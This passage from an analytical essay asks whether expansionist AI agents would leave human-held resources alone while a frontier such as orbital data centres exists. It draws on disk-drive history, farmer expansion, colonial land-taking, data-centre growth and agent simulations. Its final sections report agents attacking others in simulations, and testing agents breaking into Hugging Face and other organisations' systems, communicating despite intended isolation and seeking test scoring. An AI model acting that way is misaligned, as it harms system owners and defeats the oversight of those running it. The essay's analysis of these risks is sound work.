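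At that point, the two groups of drive makers had divided the market and were not competing. But the capacity of 8-inch drives grew by more than 40 percent a year, while the capacity that mainframe buyers wanted grew by about 15 percent. At those rates, drives with half the capacity a customer needs would catch up in about three and a half years, and drives with a tenth would catch up in about 12. Small mainframes needed less storage, so the new companies won those customers first and then moved up to the larger machines. According to Christensen, the makers of 14-inch drives all eventually left the industry.

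The established firms had engineers who could build small drives. Christensen and Bower argue that these firms underfunded the projects because their most important customers didn't want the product. Igami (2011), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, used data from 1981 to 1998 to test a related explanation, that a new drive would take sales from the drives an established firm already made. He found that this held established firms back even though they could develop new drives more cheaply than entrants and had a strong motive to develop them first.

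Unlike Tilman's plants, the 8-inch drive makers became stronger competitors by growing in an empty market, where sales paid for engineering and building each drive helped them design a better one. An AI agent that went into asteroid mining might likewise learn to build better machines and run them more cheaply, and so become a stronger competitor to the humans who were relieved to see it go.

### How often this happens

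Disk drives may be an unusual case. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked 77 examples that Christensen and his coauthor Michael Raynor had used to illustrate the theory, and published the results in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* They surveyed and interviewed experts on each case about four parts of the theory:

| What the theory says | Cases where the experts disagreed |
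|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 31% |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 78% |
| Incumbents could have responded but failed to | 39% |
| Incumbents floundered because of the newcomer | 38% |

Only seven cases, or 9 percent, fitted all four parts. Even in disk drives the evidence is mixed. *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches* (King and Tucci, 2002) examined whether experience in old markets kept drive makers out of new ones, and *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (King, 2017) lists it among the studies that contradict the theory's basic predictions. Christensen and Bower warned that 1.8-inch drives would displace larger ones, but the larger drives stayed dominant and manufacturers stopped making the 1.8-inch kind.

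For holders of settled resources, though, the last row of the table matters more than the other three, because losing most of a market hurts them just as much whatever the cause. The experts rejected most of Christensen's explanation but agreed that incumbents had floundered in 62 percent of the cases. King explains that he and Baatartogtokh counted a firm as floundering if it lost a substantial share of its market.

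Christensen and Raynor chose the examples to show incumbents losing, so the 62 percent figure doesn't measure how often newcomers defeat incumbents in general. Even in this sample, though, incumbents survived in 29 cases. For example, catalogue sales coexisted with department stores, and online law schools served different students from physical ones.

Some other reasons that incumbents lost would apply to AI agents too. In at least 30 percent of the cases, a new opportunity set off something like a gold rush. Established firms joined in and often chose well, but so many newcomers tried different things that one of them usually found the best business. An AI agent that could run a thousand copies, each trying a different plan, would have the same advantage. In at least 40 percent of the cases, conditions changed to favour large scale, as when railways let a few big plants supply meat to much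 of the United States and local slaughterhouses closed.

Some threatened incumbents moved into new markets instead of defending their old ones. The photographic company Fujifilm used its knowledge of chemicals to make coatings for flat screens, and by 2017 digital cameras brought in only about 5 percent of its sales. Humans who lost a market to AI agents could try to do the same, but only if the agents were weaker in some other market.

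### Farmers and hunter-gatherers in Europe

Early farmers had much more time than any company to settle into a division of territory. Farming spread from the Aegean about 8,500 years ago and reached Britain about 6,000 years ago, averaging roughly one kilometre a year. Ancient DNA shows that it spread mostly because farmers moved and had children, not because hunter-gatherers copied their neighbours.

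The farmers first looked for fertile, easily worked soil, so hunter-gatherers could keep living in forests, in wetlands and along coasts, sometimes close to farming villages. In a cave at Blätterhöhle in western Germany, Ruth Bollongino and colleagues (2013) found the remains of both farmers and people who lived largely on fish, from about 2,000 years after farming reached the region.

Over time, many hunter-gatherers joined farming communities. Mark Lipson and colleagues (2017) analysed the DNA of 180 people from Hungary, Germany and Spain and found that the proportion of local hunter-gatherer ancestry in farmers gradually increased. It was only a few percent among the first farmers in central Europe, but often 20 percent or more a couple of thousand years later. The hunter-gatherers left many descendants, but lost their separate communities and most of their territory.

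Hunter-gatherers held out longest in places that didn't suit the farmers. In 2025, Iñigo Olalde and colleagues reported that people in the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse still had about half their ancestry from hunter-gatherers around 2500 BC, up to 3,000 years after such ancestry had become much rarer in other parts of the continent. These people took up some farming practices and married some women from farming groups, but they were not replaced by newcomers. This resembles Bardi's example of grass growing above the treeline.

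Such an arrangement can end suddenly, as it did in Denmark. Farmers stopped short of Denmark for more than 1,000 years, while hunter-gatherers there lived well on fish, shellfish and seals. About 5,900 years ago, farmers moved in. Morten Allentoft and colleagues (2024) studied the DNA of 100 people from ancient Denmark and found that the newcomers replaced the hunter-gatherers within a few generations and absorbed very few of them. We can't tell from DNA how much of this was due to violence, disease or larger families. About 1,000 years later, people with ancestry from the steppes to the east replaced the farmers in turn.

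Farming could feed more children from a given area than hunting and gathering could, so farmers, like Argentine ants, were numerous enough both to settle new land and to hold or contest occupied land.

### Land that settlers called empty

European settlers in North America often described the land they took as empty or unused. In 1620, English colonists built Plymouth at Patuxet, a Wampanoag village whose people had died in an epidemic a few years before. European visitors had probably brought the disease. In the terms of the earlier models, Europeans had raised the vacancy rate before they settled. Elsewhere, colonists treated hunting grounds and resting fields as unclaimed because nobody had fenced or ploughed them.

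Whether land counts as a frontier depends partly on whose use of it counts. A company that wants to cover a desert with solar panels might consider the land unused, even though herders cross it every year to graze their animals. AI agents could likewise classify land as unused when people are using it.

Justin Farrell and colleagues (2021) compared the historical and present lands of Indigenous nations in what is now the United States. They estimate that these nations lost nearly 99 percent of their land. About 42 percent of the nations in the historical records have no federally or state-recognized land today. The rest hold, on average, an area 2.6 percent the size of their historical territory. The present lands are an average of 239 kilometres from the historical ones and tend to be hotter, drier and less likely to have oil and gas underneath.

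Farrell and colleagues had to estimate old territories from incomplete documents, many written by colonial governments, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, Indigenous nations kept land mainly where settlers saw little to gain from taking it, a pattern that is hard to explain as a free division of territory.

American settlers passed over the Great Plains before later settling them, which is the closest human case to an agent that leaves and then comes back. Early nineteenth-century maps labelled much of the region the Great American Desert, and in the 1840s and 1850s several hundred thousand settlers crossed it on their way to Oregon, California and Utah. An observer at the time might have concluded that settlers didn't want the Plains.

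But the United States kept getting richer, and its population grew from about four million in 1790 to about 50 million in 1880. Railways, which reached California in 1869, brought soldiers and commercial hunters to the Plains and carried hides away. Hunters cut the number of bison, the main food of the Lakota and other Plains nations, from tens of millions to about a thousand.

An 1868 treaty reserved the western half of present-day South Dakota, including the Black Hills, for the "absolute and undisturbed use" of the Lakota and other Sioux nations. In 1874, an army expedition reported gold in the hills, and Congress took them in 1877. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government owed the Sioux more than $100 million for the taking. The Sioux have refused the money and still ask for the land.

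The margin premise failed here because the value of the land changed. The Black Hills weren't worth a war to the United States until gold was found there, and by then growth elsewhere had made the war easier to win. The defence premise failed because the treaty bound the stronger side only as long as that side chose to honour it. The Cherokee had already learned this. They won a Supreme Court case against Georgia in 1832, but soldiers still forced about 16,000 of them west in 1838 and 1839, and thousands died.

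### Farmers who kept their land

Expanding powers did not always take local people's land. Most West African farmers kept theirs through decades of European rule, and the Gold Coast, now Ghana, shows several reasons why.

Disease was the first thing that protected Gold Coast farmers from European settlers. In the early nineteenth century, nearly half of the British soldiers in Sierra Leone, further along the same coast, died each year, mostly from malaria and yellow fever. Few Europeans wanted to settle where the death rate was so high. Quinine later made malaria less deadly, and Britain took political control of the Gold Coast, so disease alone would not have protected the farmers for good.

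They also organized legal resistance. In the 1890s, the colonial government proposed a law that would have given it control over land it considered unoccupied. Chiefs and lawyers formed the Aborigines' Rights Protection Society in 1897 and sent a delegation to London, and the British government dropped the plan.

African farmers then planted cocoa on their own land, and by 1911 the colony was the world's largest producer. Britain could tax the trade and profit from the exports without running the farms. In Kenya, by contrast, the cool highlands suited European settlers, and the colonial government gave them much of the best farmland there.

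The Gold Coast farmers were lucky that these protections overlapped. Disease kept settlers away until the law could protect the land, and cocoa then gave the government a reason to keep the arrangement. But the farmers did not regain political independence until 1957. An AI agent might also find it worthwhile to leave people on their land while controlling the laws, power supply and trade they depend on.

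### Differences from AI agents

These histories count against the claim that actors able to plan and trade will leave settled resources alone when they have a frontier to move to. They don't show how likely AI agents are to take those resources, because there are few cases, and historians and business scholars tend to write about dramatic changes.

In all these cases, the two sides had roughly similar abilities. The Lakota became expert with horses and rifles, which Europeans had brought to the continent. Hunter-gatherers could learn to farm, and companies can copy a rival or buy it, as Disney bought the computer-animation studio Pixar. These ways of catching up would help people much less against an AI agent that could do nearly everything better and learned faster, so the cases may make the holders' position look safer than it would be.

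Business failures are a poor guide to how much people would suffer if they lost out to AI agents. When a disk-drive maker closes, its staff can find other jobs, and its investors may own shares in the company that beat it. People who lost the land and energy that keep them alive would have no similar fallback unless they owned part of the agents.

The biggest difference between these histories and the AI case is how much each side needed the other's work. French and British fur traders in North America relied on Indigenous hunters for pelts, so they had good reason to stay on friendly terms, and many married into Indigenous families. Settlers who came to farm wanted the same land without its inhabitants, and their relations with Indigenous people were usually far worse. Today's AI systems still depend on people to build and power their computers, so they are closer to the fur traders, but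 an agent that could maintain its own machines would be much more like the farmers.

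## What AI agents and their infrastructure do now

AI agents do not yet decide where to build data centres, and they seldom decide which markets to enter. Companies make nearly all of these choices, so the record of them shows where investment is profitable today, not what an expansionist agent would want. That record is still relevant to the margin premise, because an agent that chose for itself would face the same prices for land, power and rockets.

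### Data centres and the grid

In November 2026, SpaceX won permission to expand both on Earth and in orbit. Texas gave it an air-pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase, its launch site on the Gulf coast, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. On 25 November the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, approved SpaceX's Starmind, a network of up to one million orbiting data centres, as Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* reports. The company that launches most of the world's satellites is also taking more land and power on the ground, much as Yudkowsky and Soares expect of an AI agent that is able to expand in both places. SpaceX may be building on the ground simply because it wants computing sooner than its rockets can put it in orbit.

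Nearly all growth in AI infrastructure so far has been on the ground. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency, puts the electricity use of the world's data centres at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, up 17 percent from 2024. Electricity use by data centres built mainly for AI rose 50 percent. The agency expects all data centres together to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3 percent of the world's electricity.

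Better efficiency has not stopped this growth. The energy AI needs for a given task has fallen at least tenfold each year, but people now also use AI to make videos and run agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text.

Most data centre developers prefer to connect to the existing grid, where they share power lines and plants with other users. In the United States, slow connections have led developers to plan their own gas-fired plants. Satellite images show that about a fifth of those projects have started clearing land or building. A site without a grid connection for backup has to build 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its own demand. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants may supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

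This resembles the ideal free distribution, in which animals spread to poorer habitat as the best habitat fills up. But building off the grid isn't the same as moving to a frontier, because the plants still need gas, land and often water that other people use. They also compete for turbines, and turbine orders rose by 70 percent in 2025.

Data centres can lower everyone's electricity bills where a grid has spare capacity, because a large and steady customer helps to pay for that capacity. Where supply is tight, their demand can push prices up.

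Other local prices can rise too. In Abilene, Texas, six of the eight buildings on one AI campus were ready by September 2026, with a capacity of 618 megawatts. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that the city's sales-tax revenue was running 34 percent ahead of the previous year and that rents had risen by nearly 50 percent. The software company Oracle promises 1,000 long-term jobs, but an earlier newspaper estimate was about 100. The campus may not be the only cause of the higher rents. Tenants in Abilene may have to leave without compensation, while homeowners can sell at a good price.

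### The pause in Texas

Residents and governments have also tried to stop data centres directly. By August 2026, developers had asked to connect 474 gigawatts of new demand to the main Texas grid, more than five times the grid's record peak and more than eight times the average power draw of all the world's data centres in 2025. Much of this requested demand is speculative, and the chair of the state's utility commission said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

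On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of these projects and a pause on new connections. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026) explains that the grid operator, ERCOT, had authority only over data centres requesting at least 75 megawatts from the grid. The pause therefore did not cover smaller sites or those that built their own power plants. It protected the shared grid but also gave developers a reason to build off-grid.

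Abbott closed much of that gap on 21 September by telling the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres, including permits for on-site power plants and for water from rivers. But the *Houston Chronicle* compared permit records with satellite images of 14 projects and found that building had continued at six or more, according to its article as quoted in Off the Kuff's *The data center pause is officially over*. Some developers used other permits, and some had no active permit. The operators said they had complied with the regulator's orders.

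Abbott lost the election on 3 November, and ten days later his office told the regulator to start issuing permits again. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January. On election day, voters in ten states backed restrictions on data centres, according to *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026). In February, people also protested in Johor, a large data-centre hub in Malaysia, about the water data centres use, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

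This evidence gives the defence premise some support, since holders can still delay very rich companies and make them pay for grid upgrades. But the Texas permit pause lasted only eight weeks and did not stop all construction during that time. Companies also have reasons to obey that an AI agent might not share, since courts can punish their executives and they have a reputation with local voters to protect.

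### What has flown and what companies have only announced

Google launched a test satellite on 1 October 2026 for Project Suncatcher, its research programme on computing in space. The satellite carries four of Google's AI chips and has solar panels rated at about one kilowatt. Google wants to test how the chips cope with radiation and extreme temperatures. The experiments will run for a year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links between them. Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space* reports that the long-term design has clusters of 81 satellites, each flying within a one-kilometre radius.

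Starcloud, a start-up that put a single Nvidia AI chip into orbit in November 2025, raised another $250 million in August 2026, according to Jewett's *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation* (2026). Another start-up, Cowboy Space, wants to build a rocket whose upper stage stays in orbit as a one-megawatt data centre. It hopes to fly the rocket in 2028 and has applied to launch up to 20,000 of these satellites. The FCC had not approved the application as of late October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cowboy Space unveils Big Iron orbital AI data center rocket* (2026).

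SpaceX has a licence but no Starmind satellites in orbit. It aims to launch the first in 2027, though the FCC gave it until November 2033. It must launch a tenth of the network by 2035 and all of it by November 2040. Each satellite would supply its computers with 175 kilowatts on average. The table compares these plans with data centres on the ground:

| | Power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
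| All data centres on Earth, 2025 | about 55 GW on average | running |
| All data centres on Earth, 2030 | about 108 GW on average | IEA projection |
| Google's test satellite | about 0.000001 GW | in orbit |
| Cowboy Space's full network | up to 20 GW | application only |
| One-tenth of Starmind, due by 2035 | 17.5 GW | licensed, none launched |
| All of Starmind, due by 2040 | 175 GW | licensed, none launched |

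Data centres on Earth draw about 55 million times as much power as Google's satellite can generate. Other companies have also flown small computers, but even if the total in orbit were 100 kilowatts, data centres on Earth would draw 550,000 times as much. But if SpaceX finished Starmind, it would have more than three times the power of all the data centres that ran in 2025 combined.

Rockets will probably be the bottleneck. PJ Media's *Waste Not, Want Not* (2026), an enthusiastic opinion column, quotes an estimate of 70 to 135 launches of SpaceX's Starship rocket per gigawatt. SpaceX is seeking approval for up to 456 Starship launches a year from its Texas site. If all of them carried data centres, they would add 3.4 to 6.5 gigawatts a year. That is less than the growth on the ground in 2025, when data centres' average power draw rose by about 8 gigawatts. With only those launches, Starmind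 would take at least 27 years to complete, so SpaceX would need more launch sites or much lighter satellites to meet its deadline.

### What orbit costs

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in 2026 that space would be the cheapest place to train AI within two or three years. Google thinks orbital computing could become feasible around 2035 if launch prices fall from between $1,500 and $2,900 a kilogram now to roughly $200. Rick Ward, founder of a company that makes computers for satellites, told Saxena that computing in orbit costs far more today than on the ground.

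By a rough calculation, launching a gigawatt of these satellites today would cost about as much as their chips. The Center for Space Environmentalism gives the weight of each satellite as 4 tonnes. A gigawatt would take about 5,700 satellites of 175 kilowatts each, or 23,000 tonnes. Launching that much would now cost between $34 billion and $66 billion, while PJ Media puts the chips at $30 billion to $50 billion. At $200 a kilogram, the launches would cost about $4.6 billion.

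A data centre in orbit gets free electricity. If power on the ground costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour (an illustrative price), a one-gigawatt data centre spends about $530 million a year on it. Even at $200 a kilogram, the savings would take nearly nine years to cover the cost of the launches, and most of the chips would be obsolete by then. This estimate leaves out the buildings and power lines that a ground site needs, as well as the satellites' panels and radiators. Saxena puts the radiator area at about 1,200 square metres per megawatt.

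Cheap energy is therefore a weaker reason to go to orbit than the wait for a grid connection on Earth, which can be five years or more in major American markets. SpaceX has also promoted the "infinite real estate" of space as an escape from opposition to data centres on the ground. Such opposition raises the cost of taking settled resources, which in the earlier allocation example sent more capital to the frontier.

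But others already use the orbits that SpaceX wants. The European Space Agency counted 16,910 satellites in orbit in early 2026, and Starmind could have 59 times as many. Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all asked the FCC to refuse the licence. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, wanted the FCC to grant approval in stages, tied to demonstrations. The FCC rejected these objections and said commercial viability was outside its remit, but it postponed a decision on how SpaceX may dispose of its higher satellites.

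The launches would also affect people on the ground. The astronomer Aaron Boley says in KALW's *Google's Project Suncatcher aims to put data centers in space* (2026) that putting each ton in orbit takes 10 to 30 tons of fuel, whose exhaust may end up in the upper atmosphere. At that ratio, launching one gigawatt of 4-tonne satellites would burn 230,000 to 690,000 tonnes of fuel.

Most of these satellites would also earn their money on Earth, by answering customers' requests or training models for companies to sell. So an AI company could run entirely on orbital hardware and still compete for the same jobs and customers as before.

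### Existing work and new markets

AI has mostly entered work that people already do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations into five groups by how well language models could help with their tasks or do them. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three.

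Older workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. If AI is the cause, this looks more like preemption than displacement, because people who have jobs mostly keep them and AI takes over some of the work when a position becomes vacant. Holders' share can shrink this way for decades without anyone forcing them out, as in the example of secure property rights.

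Critics think something other than AI may explain the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed higher interest rates. In the August update, employment among the youngest workers fell by 18 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for exposure to interest rates barely changes this result. Controlling for education and remote work as well reduces the gap to 8 points, and the margin of error is wide enough that the true difference could be zero.

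That weakens the case for AI as the cause but doesn't refute it. Graduates' jobs rely on written knowledge, which may be why AI affects them most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the trends began before ChatGPT and that the gap is smaller in national surveys. They don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford.

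Some of the best evidence that AI has affected employment comes from usage data. Anthropic publishes an index of what people ask its model Claude to do and whether they hand over the whole task or work on it with Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over. It did not fall in the same way in occupations where users mostly worked with Claude, and older workers' employment in that second group tended to grow.

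The index can't show whether AI is also creating new markets, because it matches each request to a US government list of tasks in existing occupations. A new kind of work would either be missing from the results or be counted as an old one. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), which uses OpenAI's data, found that more than 70 percent of messages from consumer accounts were unrelated to paid work by mid-2025. Some of those messages probably replaced web searches or a tutor, but many asked for help that nobody would have paid a person to give. Those requests are the closest thing in this evidence to a market without suppliers, and companies serve it while also selling AI for existing work.

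### Simulations of agents that compete for resources

Companies' decisions are weak evidence of how an AI agent would behave if it could choose for itself. Simulations let agents choose in a simple world. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents on a 30-by-30 grid based on Sugarscape, an older simulation of foragers. An agent used one unit of energy to stay still for a step and two to move, and it died when its energy ran out. Each source of food gave it 50 units, and new sources kept appearing. It could share energy with neighbours, kill one to take its energy, or use 150 units to produce offspring. Its instructions described these options without giving it a goal.

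When food was plentiful and attacks were impossible, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini multiplied exponentially for 200 steps. Their instructions mentioned reproduction as an option, and in at least one of the experiments they also received a list of their descendants at every step. Both could have prompted them to reproduce, so the growth may not reflect a drive to expand.

A later experiment capped the population at 60 and concentrated the food in two areas. Agents running on GPT-4.1-mini moved little once they had enough, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring. Only the GPT-4o agents attacked others, and they did so occasionally. If agents that roam further are also more willing to attack, that counts against the trade-off premise, but two models are far too few to show a pattern.

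The researchers then put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They ran the test with the normal instructions and again with one extra sentence telling the agent that it was playing a simulation game:

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0 | 0 |
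| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masumori and Ikegami's description of these results as evidence of a survival instinct seems too strong. Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials for each model and set of instructions. A single sentence also cut GPT-4o's attack rate by four-fifths. The paper's summary attributes attack rates above 80 percent to the "strongest models", although only GPT-4o reached that level and the newer GPT-4.1 never attacked. The test also had no frontier, so it can't show whether an agent would rather travel to new food than kill a neighbour for its food.

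Another test comes a little closer to that choice. The researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of deadly poison. GPT-4o complied in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always did. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had never attacked in the test without food, so some models that accept danger leave others alone. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had attacked in half its trials.

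In other simulations, agents share a resource that they can exhaust. In GovSim, which Piatti, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit, so the agents can take a total of 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. If they take much more, the stock collapses. The agents can talk between catches. The researchers also ran versions with a shared pasture and with pollution, and tested 15 models. Most models exhausted the resource, and even the best one sustained it for the full year in fewer than 54 percent of runs.

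In one variant, a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined four agents that had learned to fish sustainably. It took a lot at first, then cut back after the others talked to it, but the group still did worse than before. This is partly encouraging for holders, since talking changed a greedy agent's behaviour. But the agents were equals, and the newcomer's profits depended on the lake surviving. An expansionist agent that could move on to another lake would have less reason to listen.

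Agents that reason more carefully do not necessarily cooperate more. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang, Sachan and colleagues (2025) had language models decide how much to pay into a common fund that benefited everyone. Some ordinary models kept contributing, while OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often let the others pay. All of these simulations used models that are at least a year old, so newer models may behave differently.

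### Agents that entered other people's systems

In 2026, AI agents operating outside simulations also took things that belonged to others. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

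In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations since April, during tests it had set up incorrectly. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites.

These agents were pursuing the tasks their developers had given them, not growth. But they did not keep to unclaimed resources, because the information they needed was on somebody else's computers. Information about how a test works exists only where someone has stored it, so an agent that needs it gains nothing from sunlight in space. A bounded agent with a small, ordinary task can therefore also intrude on resources that others hold, even when unclaimed resources are plentiful and open to it.

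Newer models may attack targets outside their assignment more often than older ones. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in September that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 percent of simulated tests, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off some of Astra's safeguards, and no real organisation was at risk.

The Hugging Face break-in also shows how much defence depends on whoever runs the agents. It took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI could then contain them, and later pause some of its training, because they ran on computers it controlled. Nobody on Earth could do the same to an agent with its own computers and power supply in space.
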